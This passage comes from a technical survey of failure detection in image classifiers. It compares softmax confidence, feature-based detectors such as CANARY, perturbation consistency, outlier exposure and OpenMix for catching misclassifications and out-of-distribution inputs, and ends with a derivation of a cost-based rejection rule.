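They conclude that Monte Carlo dropout helps when there are many classes and hurts when there are few. But the comparison doesn't isolate the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while TinyImageNet has 500. The images also differ, as does the classifier's accuracy, which directly affects AUGRC.

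The best results with and without dropout can also come from different training methods. On CIFAR-10, the 3.91 came from Deep Gamblers, which adds an "abstain" output to the network during training, and the 4.54 came from ConfidNet, which trains a second network to predict the probability of the true class. In the one ConfidNet run that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier list in detail, apparently without Monte Carlo dropout, the learned confidence had an AUGRC of 4.45, so most of the gap between 3.91 and 4.54 may be due to the training method.

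The SuperCIFAR-100 row is also odd because its error figure is much higher than CIFAR-100's, even though SuperCIFAR-100 has fewer classes. In FD-Shifts, the test images for this dataset include subclasses that the network never saw in training, such as a new kind of fish. If Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept that design, the row shows errors under covariate shift.

Earlier results don't support the class-count explanation. Jaeger and colleagues also trained VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, where Monte Carlo dropout lowered MSP's AURC for errors from 5.62 to 5.23. Their accuracy and AUROC figures imply that AUGRC fell too, from about 4.9 to 4.6, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues found improvements with 40 classes (from 75 to 66) and with 200 (from 42 to 39).

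Dropout can also do harm on a larger problem. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the FD-Shifts transformer's AURC rose from 86 to 113 with dropout, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 68%. The number of classes is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to use dropout. A test on held-out ID images would show whether it helps error detection.

### Misclassified ID images in an OOD test

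Researchers who measure OOD detection must decide how to treat the ID images that the network misclassifies. They usually count them among the inputs to accept. Jaeger and colleagues leave them out, as do Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. Kim and colleagues, in their combined measure, count them among the inputs to reject. The choice can change which score ranks highest, as it does for the ten inputs to the cat-and-dog network.

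| Misclassified ID inputs | MSP, AUROC | Energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Count as inputs to accept | 69% | 100% |
| Left out | 83% | 100% |
| Count as inputs to reject | 88% | 83% |

All the rows use the same network and scores, but removing the errors from the test raises MSP's result by 14 points, and counting them as inputs to reject moves it ahead of the energy score.

Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by ranking 12 scores with and without the classifier's errors. For VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, MSP ranked second without the errors and seventh with them, which is the usual practice. The network misclassified about a quarter of its ID inputs. The transformer misclassified only about 8%, and MSP's rank was the same with or without the errors. The protocol therefore matters most for inaccurate classifiers, which also most need a reject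 option.

The case for leaving errors out is that the usual practice rewards a score for accepting wrong predictions, which a safety feature should reject. Counting errors as inputs to reject would solve that problem, but Jaeger and colleagues argue that the test would then no longer measure novelty alone. A team that wants to know whether its inputs have changed still needs the usual practice, because a blurry photo of a cat should not set off an alarm for new kinds of object.

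Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left misclassified inputs out of their OOD test, which favours scores like MSP. MSP still lost its lead there, which makes the reversal they found more convincing. Including those inputs, as is usual, would probably have widened the gap.

A drawback of combining everything into one measure is that the result depends on the mix of inputs. The CIFAR test of Kim and colleagues had about 1,000 misclassified images and nearly 30,000 OOD images, so errors made up only about 3% of the inputs to reject. The energy method had a slightly lower, and so better, combined AURC than MSP (762 compared with 773), even though its AURC for errors alone was more than twice as high (162 compared with 75). A system that receives mostly familiar images would have far more errors than OOD images to catch, so MSP could easily rank above the energy method there.

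## Confident errors on ImageNet: what internal features add to softmax confidence

A system that automatically accepts confident predictions also accepts confident mistakes. MSP can't catch these by itself because it ranks them near the top. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibrating the probabilities rarely helps. Rescaling the scores to match the true error rate seldom changes the order of the predictions, and for a given classifier, excess AURC depends only on that order. To move a confident mistake down the ranking, a detector needs information that MSP lacks, which might come from the network's internal features.

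Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested this on networks that classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used ImageNet-C (15 artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, each at five strengths), ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions). All the images belong to ImageNet classes, so the tests measure error detection under covariate shift, not detection of new classes. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct from wrong predictions, averaged over the 77 conditions. TrustScore compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

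| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Energy | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, all classes | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| fDBD | 81.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| TrustScore | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |

MSP had the best average on all three networks. The Mahalanobis distance scored 42% with ViT-B/16, which is hard to interpret because it scored 80% with the same network on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of everyday objects.

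### Why most feature distances duplicate MSP

MSP reduces the whole feature vector to one number. With two classes, it depends on the features $f$ only through the difference between the logits, which is $(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}})\cdot f$ plus a constant. Moving $f$ at right angles to $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$ leaves MSP unchanged, however far it moves. With more classes, this holds for small movements. If $W$ is the weight matrix of the last layer and $v$ the vector of logits, the gradient of MSP with respect to the features is

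$$\nabla_f \text{MSP} = W^\top \nabla_v \text{MSP}$$

A small step in feature space at right angles to the gradient of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't change MSP to first order. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so these steps span 767 dimensions.

That number doesn't measure how much useful information MSP misses, because any smooth score that returns a single value, including a distance, has the same property. Shin and Kim treat the argument as giving only a necessary condition, that a second score must respond to changes MSP ignores. Those changes must also affect whether the label is likely to be right. Suppose a network correctly labels 80% of inputs with an MSP of 0.8, but 95% of the half with typical features and 65% of the half with unusual ones. MSP is accurate on average, yet a measure of typicality would improve the ranking. *Know When to Abstain* proves that MSP is optimal,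 but the proof excludes this case because it assumes that MSP equals the chance of a correct label for each input.

Most feature distances respond mainly to how clearly an image belongs to one class and not another, which MSP already reflects. Training pushes the classes apart along directions that the last layer uses to compute the logits, so these directions largely determine a distance over the full feature vector. If a blurry cat image lies halfway between the cat and dog clusters, its distance is large and its MSP is low for the same reason. The distance may therefore catch many errors when used alone but add little to MSP, which Shin and Kim call conditional redundancy.

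In their account, the useful extra information is how unusual the residual is for the predicted class. The residual is what remains of the features after removing the directions along which the training features vary most. An image may have a high logit for "dog" but a residual unlike those of the dogs that the network labelled correctly, which is a reason to doubt the label.

A factorial experiment varied three design choices: how to remove the main directions, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only those of its predicted class. On ViT-B/16, restricting the comparison to the predicted class had the largest effect, adding 5.6 points of AUROC when the residual score was used alone, compared with 2.1 for the method of removing directions and 1.5 for the distance measure. When the score was combined with MSP, this advantage shrank to about 0.2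 points, so most of the 5.6 points came from errors that MSP already ranked low. The remaining advantage was still useful on ImageNet-A, where comparing with the predicted class improved on MSP for every network, while comparing with all classes made ViT-B/16 worse than MSP alone.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) gives a more general reason why OOD scores are bad at detecting errors. The ideal rule for avoiding errors depends on the probability of the most likely class, while the ideal rule for OOD detection depends on how common an input is among ID data relative to OOD data. A good OOD score will therefore accept an ambiguous photograph of a familiar animal.

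### The CANARY algorithm

Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, needs no further training of the network. It works as follows:

1. Collect the feature vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 512 directions along which they vary most.
2. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from each feature vector and remove those directions. If the columns of $V$ are the 512 directions, the residual is $r = (I - VV^\top)(f-\mu)$. Store the training residuals by class.
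3. For a new image, compute the residual and measure its distance to the 100th nearest stored residual of the predicted class.
4. Convert both scores to percentiles using correctly classified validation images. Let $s_m$ be the share of those images with a lower MSP, and $s_r$ the share with a larger distance.
5. Combine the two percentiles with a weight $w$:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim choose $w$ to maximise AUROC on clean validation images, then keep it fixed for the shifted ones. The chosen $w$ ranged from 0.70 on EfficientNet-B4 to 0.95 on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, so MSP always gets more weight than the residual. Suppose image A has $s_m = 0.4$ and $s_r = 0.6$, while image B has $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.01$. MSP alone ranks B higher. With $w = 0.95$, the combined scores are −0.90 for A and −0.72 for B, so B still ranks higher. With $w = 0.70$, they are −0.79 and −1.74,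 and B's very unusual residual moves it below A.

The nearest-neighbour distance has the advantage of assuming no particular distribution for the residuals. On ViT-B/16, where the residuals were close to Gaussian, fitting a separate Gaussian to each class detected errors about as well as nearest neighbours, with AUROCs of 74.8% and 74.7%. On ConvNeXt-B, where extreme values were more common, nearest neighbours did better, with an AUROC of 77.1% against 74.6% for the Gaussian.

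The evidence for removing the main directions is weaker. Shin and Kim write that a detector can avoid redundancy only by removing them, but their results suggest otherwise. When they varied the number of directions removed, starting from zero, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.2 points on the five main networks. On Swin-B, it changed by less than 0.1 points, although CANARY's gain over MSP there was 0.8 points. Combining the scores apparently cancels the duplicated information even when no directions are removed, so the main benefit of removing them would be shorter stored vectors.

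### Gains over MSP on five networks

The table compares CANARY with MSP on the same 77 conditions. It reports excess AURC (AURC minus the best possible AURC) multiplied by 1,000. The first column shows how well MSP detects errors on clean validation images.

| Network | MSP, clean AUROC | Excess AURC, MSP | Excess AURC, CANARY | AUROC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 58.2 | 57.8 | 0.08 |
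| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 82.3 | 81.3 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 61.4 | 56.9 | 0.45 |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 74.2 | 66.6 | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 87.5 | 78.0 | 0.88 |

The gain was larger on models where MSP was weaker. Excess AURC fell by 11% on EfficientNet-B4 but by less than 1% on ViT-B/16.

CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 conditions across the five networks, and its worst loss in AUROC was 0.02 points. This is good evidence that adding the residual is safe, but 375 of the conditions are artificial corruptions of the same photographs, so they are far from independent. The high weight on MSP also prevents large losses. The other ten conditions, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R on each network, are more informative. CANARY improved AUROC in all ten, by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

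Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same design and pretraining but different fine-tuning. The version with the better MSP (87.8% on clean images) gained 0.08 points from CANARY, and the other (86.5%) gained 0.42. They attribute the difference in gain to the quality of MSP. Architecture can't explain the difference, but fine-tuning also changes the features, so the version with the weaker MSP may have had more informative residuals.

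Although OOD scores are worse at finding errors on average, fDBD, which uses distances to the boundaries between classes, beat both MSP and CANARY on ImageNet-R with all five networks. Its AUROCs ranged from 83.7% to 86.8%, compared with 82.9% to 85.2% for CANARY. It also had a higher average than CANARY on corrupted CIFAR-100 images with both networks tested. A team that knows it will face shifts like these might do better with fDBD alone, but on ImageNet it scored up to 6.6 points below MSP in a single condition.

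CANARY can't detect a confident error if the image has features typical of the wrong class. For example, it would miss a drawing of a husky whose features match those of an ordinary malamute. For the same reason, it would probably miss the wolf that resembles a dog, although Shin and Kim did not test new classes.

### Combination rules and the logit margin

Adding an internal feature to MSP can make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured each test image's distance to the average features of its predicted class. The distance detected errors with an AUROC of 82.2%, compared with 92.3% for MSP. A logistic regression on MSP and entropy reached 92.4%, but adding the distance lowered it to 88.1%. Among the 5,000 most trusted of the 10,000 predictions, the number of errors rose from 8 to 34.

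Gogulapati suggests that the distance changed the order of the many predictions with an MSP close to 1, where even tiny differences in MSP are useful for ranking. Logistic regression doesn't directly penalise this change because it fits the probability of an error, not the order of the predictions. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it covered only one training run and clean images.

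Shin and Kim's results also suggest that how the scores are combined matters. They multiplied the kernel PCA error, a feature-based OOD score, by MSP, as the score's designers do for OOD detection. This lowered AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 points on four networks. With CANARY's percentiles and tuned weight, the results ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of less than half a point.

*Know When to Abstain* makes distances more useful for detecting errors. It measures how close an image is to training images that the network classified correctly and how close it is to those that the network misclassified, then takes the difference. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for EVA, a large image classifier, averaged over ImageNet and three test sets that mix in shifted images.

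| Score | AURC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 56.0 |
| MSP | 54.3 |
| Difference of two Mahalanobis distances | 41.8 |
| Logit margin | 41.1 |
| Margin and difference combined | 38.6 |

The distance alone did slightly worse than MSP, but the difference of distances did much better. The logit margin, which needs no stored features, did better still, and adding the difference of distances to it improved it only modestly. Shin and Kim did not include the margin among their 19 baselines, so the logits alone may provide some of CANARY's gain on networks with a weak MSP.

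### Agreement across altered copies of an image

A detector can also alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used six mild alterations: a two-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of altered copies that keep the original label and a measure of how little the top probability changes.

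They begin with an inequality that explains why this score might duplicate the margin. Let $\gamma$ be the margin on the original image and $\Delta$ the change in the logits after an alteration. The label changes only if some class $j$ catches up with the top class $t$, which requires

$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_t \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

With a margin of 3, for example, the label can't change unless the logits move by at least 2.1. The original output already contains the margin, so the altered copies can add information only if logits that start out the same tend to move differently for correct and wrong predictions.

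Kalita and Singh tested this in 84 runs by sorting each run's images into ten groups with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated correct from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 51.5%, barely above chance. This tests redundancy more directly than Shin and Kim's factorial experiment, where any change to the feature score has less effect once MSP has most of the weight.

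The table compares the consistency score with MSP. The first three rows show how well each score detects errors on clean images, and the rest show how well it separates ordinary CIFAR-10 images from new or attacked ones. The attack changes each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range to make the network give a wrong label.

| Test | MSP | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, pretrained convolutional networks | 87.6% | 81.9% |
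| Errors, pretrained transformers | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Errors, networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| New inputs, SVHN | 89.0% | 84.1% |
| New inputs, CIFAR-100 | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Attacked images | 37.0% | 82.9% |

On clean images, consistency was worse than MSP in every family of networks and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. A prediction can also be stable and wrong. On retinal scans, the convolutional networks were only 62% to 65% accurate but kept the same label on 91% to 93% of altered copies, partly because two of the four classes were rare in training and the networks consistently assigned many images from those classes to more common ones.

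Kalita and Singh also tested a score that averages predictions instead of measuring agreement. It used different alterations, horizontal flips and two-pixel shifts. The confidence of the averaged prediction detected errors with an AUROC of 93.9% on the CIFAR-10 networks, about two points higher than MSP.

Consistency helped most when something had made the network's confidence misleading. The attack gave wrong labels very high confidence, so MSP fell below chance. With twice the pixel budget, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, but only 6% of those attacks changed the label, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored the detector. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, consistency was 5 to 11 points better than the margin at detecting errors. Blurring was the most useful alteration there because it removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring may have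 depended on the noise.

That advantage is difficult to use in practice. A model that combined consistency with confidence improved AUROC on noisy images by 13 points when Kalita and Singh trained it on labelled examples of the same corruption. The gain was only 0.9 points when they trained it on clean images, and 0.2 when they trained it on other families of corruption. CANARY's gains were often small too, but they carried over to shifted images even though its weight was chosen only on clean ones. CANARY needs one pass through the network per image, while the consistency score needs seven.

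## Training with outlier images: effects on novelty detection and on error detection

The detectors described so far mostly read a score from a classifier that someone else has already trained. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the classifier itself. During training, the network also sees a large collection of outliers, images that belong to none of its classes, and learns to give every class the same probability on them. The loss is

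$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 0.5 for images. If the cat-and-dog network gives an aeroplane a 97% probability of being a dog, the outlier term is 1.78. At 50% each, it reaches its minimum of 0.69. The term equals the energy score minus the average logit, so it flattens the logits without directly lowering their overall level.

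For CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used web photographs as outliers, removed any that also appeared in CIFAR, and fine-tuned trained networks for ten epochs. They tested on OOD datasets not used in training. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 88% on CIFAR-100. On Places365, with ImageNet photographs as outliers, it rose from 67% to 91%. When the outliers were instead images distorted with noise, the network memorised the distortion and became no better at detecting anything else.

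A short calculation suggests how this training could affect errors. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is smallest when

$$p_k = w\,q_k + \frac{1-w}{K}, \qquad w = \frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})}{p(x \mid \text{ID}) + \lambda\, p(x \mid \text{outlier})},$$

where $q_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for a familiar image. MSP then becomes $1/K + w(\max_k q_k - 1/K)$, which combines certainty about the label with familiarity. An aeroplane deep on the dog side of the boundary has a $w$ near zero, so its MSP drops to about 50%, as it should for OOD detection. But the best ranking for errors depends on $\max_k q_k$ alone. Suppose a hairless cat is 95% likely to be a cat but resembles some outliers, with a $w$ of 0.5. An ordinary photograph has a $w$ of 0.9 and an 80% chance of a correct label. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.77, so the safer prediction now ranks lower.

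### Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on error detection. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without 300,000 random photographs as outliers, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives AUROCs for MSP, with the OOD figures averaged over six datasets.

| Training set and network | Errors, standard | Errors, with outliers | OOD, standard | OOD, with outliers |
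|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.9% | 83.8% | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 88.5% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.2% | 84.3% | 76.8% | 88.5% |

On CIFAR-100, training with outlier images improved OOD detection by about 12 points but worsened error detection by one or two. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for error detection hardly changed on two of the three networks, but the effect was larger at a strict threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the Wide ResNet's correct predictions, the share of its errors that were also accepted rose from 30% to 39%.

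Accuracy fell too, by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and by two to three points on CIFAR-100. The drop in accuracy can't explain all of the harm, because excess AURC, which removes most of the effect of accuracy, still rose by 14% to 30% on CIFAR-100. The one measure that improved was the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which rose slightly on all three networks on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because there were more errors to find. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ so that fine-tuning would barely affect accuracy. Zhu and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ but apparently applied the loss throughout training, so a short fine-tuning might do less harm.

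They attribute the harm to compression. Outlier exposure lowered the average confidence of correct predictions, which narrowed the gap in confidence between them and the errors. Lower confidence can't fully explain the harm, because lowering every score in proportion would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. They also found that the distance between images of the same class shrank in feature space relative to the distance between classes. Tighter classes leave more empty space for unfamiliar images, but a cat image misclassified as a dog often already lies inside the dog cluster, and tightening that cluster brings it closer to the images of dogs.

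### Calibration and OOD methods that harm error detection

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, by the same four researchers, extended the comparison. Some of the methods they tested aim to improve calibration. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than 100% for the correct class and spreads the remainder over all classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. LogitNorm, an OOD method, normalises the logits during training. The table shows AUROCs for detecting errors with ResNet110.

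| Method | Purpose | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, MSP | Baseline | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Focal loss | Calibration | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| Mixup | Calibration | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Label smoothing | Calibration | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| LogitNorm | OOD detection | 88.8% | 79.6% |
| Maximum logit | OOD detection | 85.0% | 77.7% |
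| Energy | OOD detection | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ODIN | OOD detection | 79.5% | 69.0% |

Outlier exposure harmed error detection the least of the six OOD methods in the study, on every network and both datasets. But the harm from a score such as energy is easy to avoid, because the score doesn't change the network and a system can still use MSP to detect errors. Outlier exposure and LogitNorm change the network, so MSP itself gets worse at detecting errors.

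The calibration methods behave this way because calibration concerns averages. A network that gives every image a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't separate any error from any correct prediction. To make this precise, the study splits the expected log loss into three parts. One measures miscalibration, another measures how much the true chance of being correct varies among images with the same score, and the third is unavoidable. Methods such as label smoothing reduce miscalibration but can increase the variation among images with the same score.

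The ideal rules for detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs reject different regions, which explains the OOD methods' results. With two overlapping classes on a line, errors and some OOD inputs cluster between the classes, so MSP can catch both. Other OOD inputs lie beyond the classes, where rejecting inputs doesn't help find errors.

### OpenMix: a reject class and mixed images

Zhu and colleagues kept the outliers and changed how the network learns from them. OpenMix adds a reject class to the $K$ existing ones and blends each outlier $\tilde{x}$ with a familiar image $x$:

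$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\,\tilde{x}$$

The target gives probability $m$ to the familiar image's class and $1-m$ to the reject class, where $m$ is random but usually close to one half. For an even blend of a cat and a landscape, the target is 50% "cat" and 50% "reject". Under outlier exposure, the landscape alone would have pushed the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" towards equality. The blends are also closer to familiar images than the original outliers are, which makes them better substitutes for misclassified images. At test time, the prediction is the original class with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score.

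Neither change was enough by itself. The table shows accuracies and error-detection AUROCs with ResNet110. In the third row, each blend's label divides the outlier's share equally among the original classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1% | 94.3% | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Reject class, no blending | 91.2% | 94.0% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
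| Blending, no reject class | 87.1% | 93.8% | 82.5% | 72.6% |
| OpenMix | 92.1% | 95.0% | 85.8% | 75.8% |

Across all three networks, the reject class changed AUROC by between −0.4 and +1.0 points and always lowered accuracy. Blending without it lowered AUROC by 2.1 to 5.4 points, more than ordinary outlier exposure had. This is good evidence that the equal-probability target causes much of the harm, since replacing it with a reject class turned the loss from blending into a gain of 0.4 to 2.0 points.

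Better accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain. RegMixup, which blends only familiar images, raised accuracy by similar amounts but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors in five of the six comparisons. The choice of outliers mattered less than it does for outlier exposure. Even Gaussian noise helped, though real photographs worked better. Blending with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, gave comparable results.

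OpenMix also improved OOD detection over standard training in all six cases, and Zhu and colleagues present it as a single method for both failures. But outlier exposure was better at detecting novelty, by 2 to 5 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 10 on CIFAR-100. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 52% with standard training, 40% with OpenMix and 5% with outlier exposure. A team worried mainly about new kinds of object would lose a lot of detection performance by choosing OpenMix over outlier exposure.

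### Accuracy on shifted images

Training a network to be uncertain on a broad set of images can also make it worse at images it should be able to label. Li and colleagues, who argue that OOD detectors measure the wrong quantity, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using TIN-597 as the source of outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six datasets with new classes, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. It didn't improve detection on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from the outliers.

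They then tested accuracy under covariate shift, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two other datasets with the same classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than ten points, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. After a change of camera, a system with this network would have fewer correct predictions to accept, however well it ranked its predictions.

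Part of the loss may come from the choice of outliers. STL-10, CINIC-10 and TIN-597 all contain ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to treat features typical of ImageNet as signs of an outlier. That wouldn't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

OpenMix had the opposite effect on corrupted images. It raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points on the three CIFAR-10 networks and the AUROC for detecting errors by 4 to 7 points, averaged over 15 corruptions at five strengths. Blending probably acts as extra training on degraded images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reject class. It does show that training with outliers doesn't have to make a network less robust to corruption.

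*AOE* (2026) argues that the equal-probability target softens predictions on outliers too much and erases useful differences between classes. It replaces the target with a smoothed version of the network's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. An outlier that looks somewhat like a truck can then keep a slightly higher probability for "truck". The argument doesn't cover error detection, but it suggests that the equal-probability target may be a poor choice even for OOD detection, the task outlier exposure was designed for.

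### Improving both tasks without an outlier collection

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* also proposes a training method that uses no outliers. It looks for flat minima, which are settings of the weights $\theta$ where small changes barely increase the loss $L$. One part of the method minimises the loss at the worst nearby setting,

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

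and the other averages the weights from late in training. The reasoning is that a correct prediction with a wide margin should survive small changes to the weights, so flat minima should favour wide margins for correct predictions. The method also prevented a problem that the study found in ordinary training, where the AUROC for errors declined in the final stages even as accuracy kept rising.

With ResNet110, the AUROC for detecting errors rose from 90.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.9% to 87.4% on CIFAR-100, which was better than OpenMix on both datasets. OOD detection with MSP improved on all three CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, it improved from 78.0% to 81.5% on the Wide ResNet but fell slightly on ResNet110. The study reports a fall from 76.8% to 71.3% on DenseNet, whereas *OpenMix* gives 77.6% for what appears to be the same test.

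The energy score worked better for OOD detection on these networks. On CIFAR-10 it reached 95.8% to 98.1%, close to outlier exposure's 98.0% to 98.6%. One network trained this way could therefore be used for both tasks, with MSP to catch errors and energy to catch novel inputs. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure still scored 2 to 9 points higher.

More recent work supports the existence of this conflict but hasn't tested it much further. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeat that outlier exposure is ineffective for detecting errors, but they cite OpenMix for this and did not run the method themselves. The benchmark of Kim and colleagues offers some independent support. Energy with outlier training was much worse than MSP at detecting errors, although that comparison changed the score as well as the training.

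OpenMix was less dependable when Liu and colleagues tested it on classifiers that recognise actions from video and optical flow, a record of how things move between frames. It raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about two points on two datasets and by 0.4 on a third, but lowered it by nearly two on the fourth.

Their own method makes artificial outliers by swapping some of the video features with some of the motion features. As in OpenMix, the target divides the probability between the true class and a reject class, and the reject class gets a larger share when more features are swapped. A second loss penalises the network when its combined prediction is less confident than its prediction from video or motion alone. This pattern was 22 to 52 percentage points more common among errors than among correct predictions. On HMDB51, a set of short action clips, either the outliers or the second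 loss alone raised the AUROC for errors from 88.3% to over 90%, and together they raised it to 92.0%. The full method improved on MSP by 1.7 to 3.7 points across all four datasets.

It also improved OOD detection on HMDB51, where average AUROC rose from 90.1% to 93.5% with MSP and from 92.6% to 94.8% with the energy score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that most evaluations still test familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately. But Liu and colleagues also ran a test in which the system had to reject both errors and clips from another dataset, and AUROC rose from 94.1% with standard training to 96.8%.

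## Rejecting errors and unfamiliar inputs with one combined score

A deployed system usually has to handle errors and unfamiliar inputs with a single decision about whether to use the prediction. The joint task is therefore to accept correctly classified ID inputs and reject both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. Kim and colleagues call this unknown detection, and Xia and Bouganis call it selective classification in the presence of OOD data.

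The three tasks differ in which groups a score must keep apart.

| Groups that the score confuses | Misclassification detection | OOD detection | Joint task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID correct and ID wrong | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| ID correct and OOD | Not tested | Harmful | Harmful |
| ID wrong and OOD | Not tested | Harmful | Harmless |

MSP often gives errors and OOD inputs similarly low scores. This hurts it in OOD detection but not here, since the system should reject both. A score that ranks misclassified cats as high as correctly classified ones does better at OOD detection but worse on the joint task. The order of errors and OOD inputs still matters a little if accepting one does more harm than accepting the other, because a system that can't reject everything should reject the more harmful inputs first.

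### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Suppose an accepted error costs $c_{\text{err}}$, an accepted OOD input costs $c_{\text{ood}}$, and any rejection costs $c_{\text{rej}}$. For a given input, let $q$ be the probability that it is OOD, and let $m$ be the probability that the top label is right if the input is ID. The expected cost of accepting has one part for each kind of mistake, so the system should reject when

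$$c_{\text{err}}\,(1-q)(1-m) + c_{\text{ood}}\,q > c_{\text{rej}}$$

Suppose a misclassification costs 1, accepting an unfamiliar input costs 5, and rejecting any input costs 0.3. If an input has probability $q = 0.10$ of being unfamiliar and confidence $m = 0.99$, the expected cost of accepting it is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 5 \times 0.10 = 0.509$, so the system should reject it. A rule based on confidence alone would accept it, because the label is almost certainly right if the input is familiar. Accepting an input with $q = 0.01$ and $m = 0.90$ has an expected cost of 0.149, which is below 0.3, so the system should accept it despite the lower confidence.

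The rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises with the probability that the input is OOD. At these costs, the thresholds are:

| Probability OOD | Lowest top-class probability accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 |
| More than 0.06 | None |

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, proved that a rule of this form is optimal. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, reached the same result and allowed different costs for rejecting ID and OOD inputs. If those two costs are equal and $c_{\text{err}} = 1$, dividing the rule above by $1-q$ and applying Bayes' theorem gives their version:

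$$(1-m) + (c_{\text{ood}} - c_{\text{rej}})\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} > c_{\text{rej}},$$

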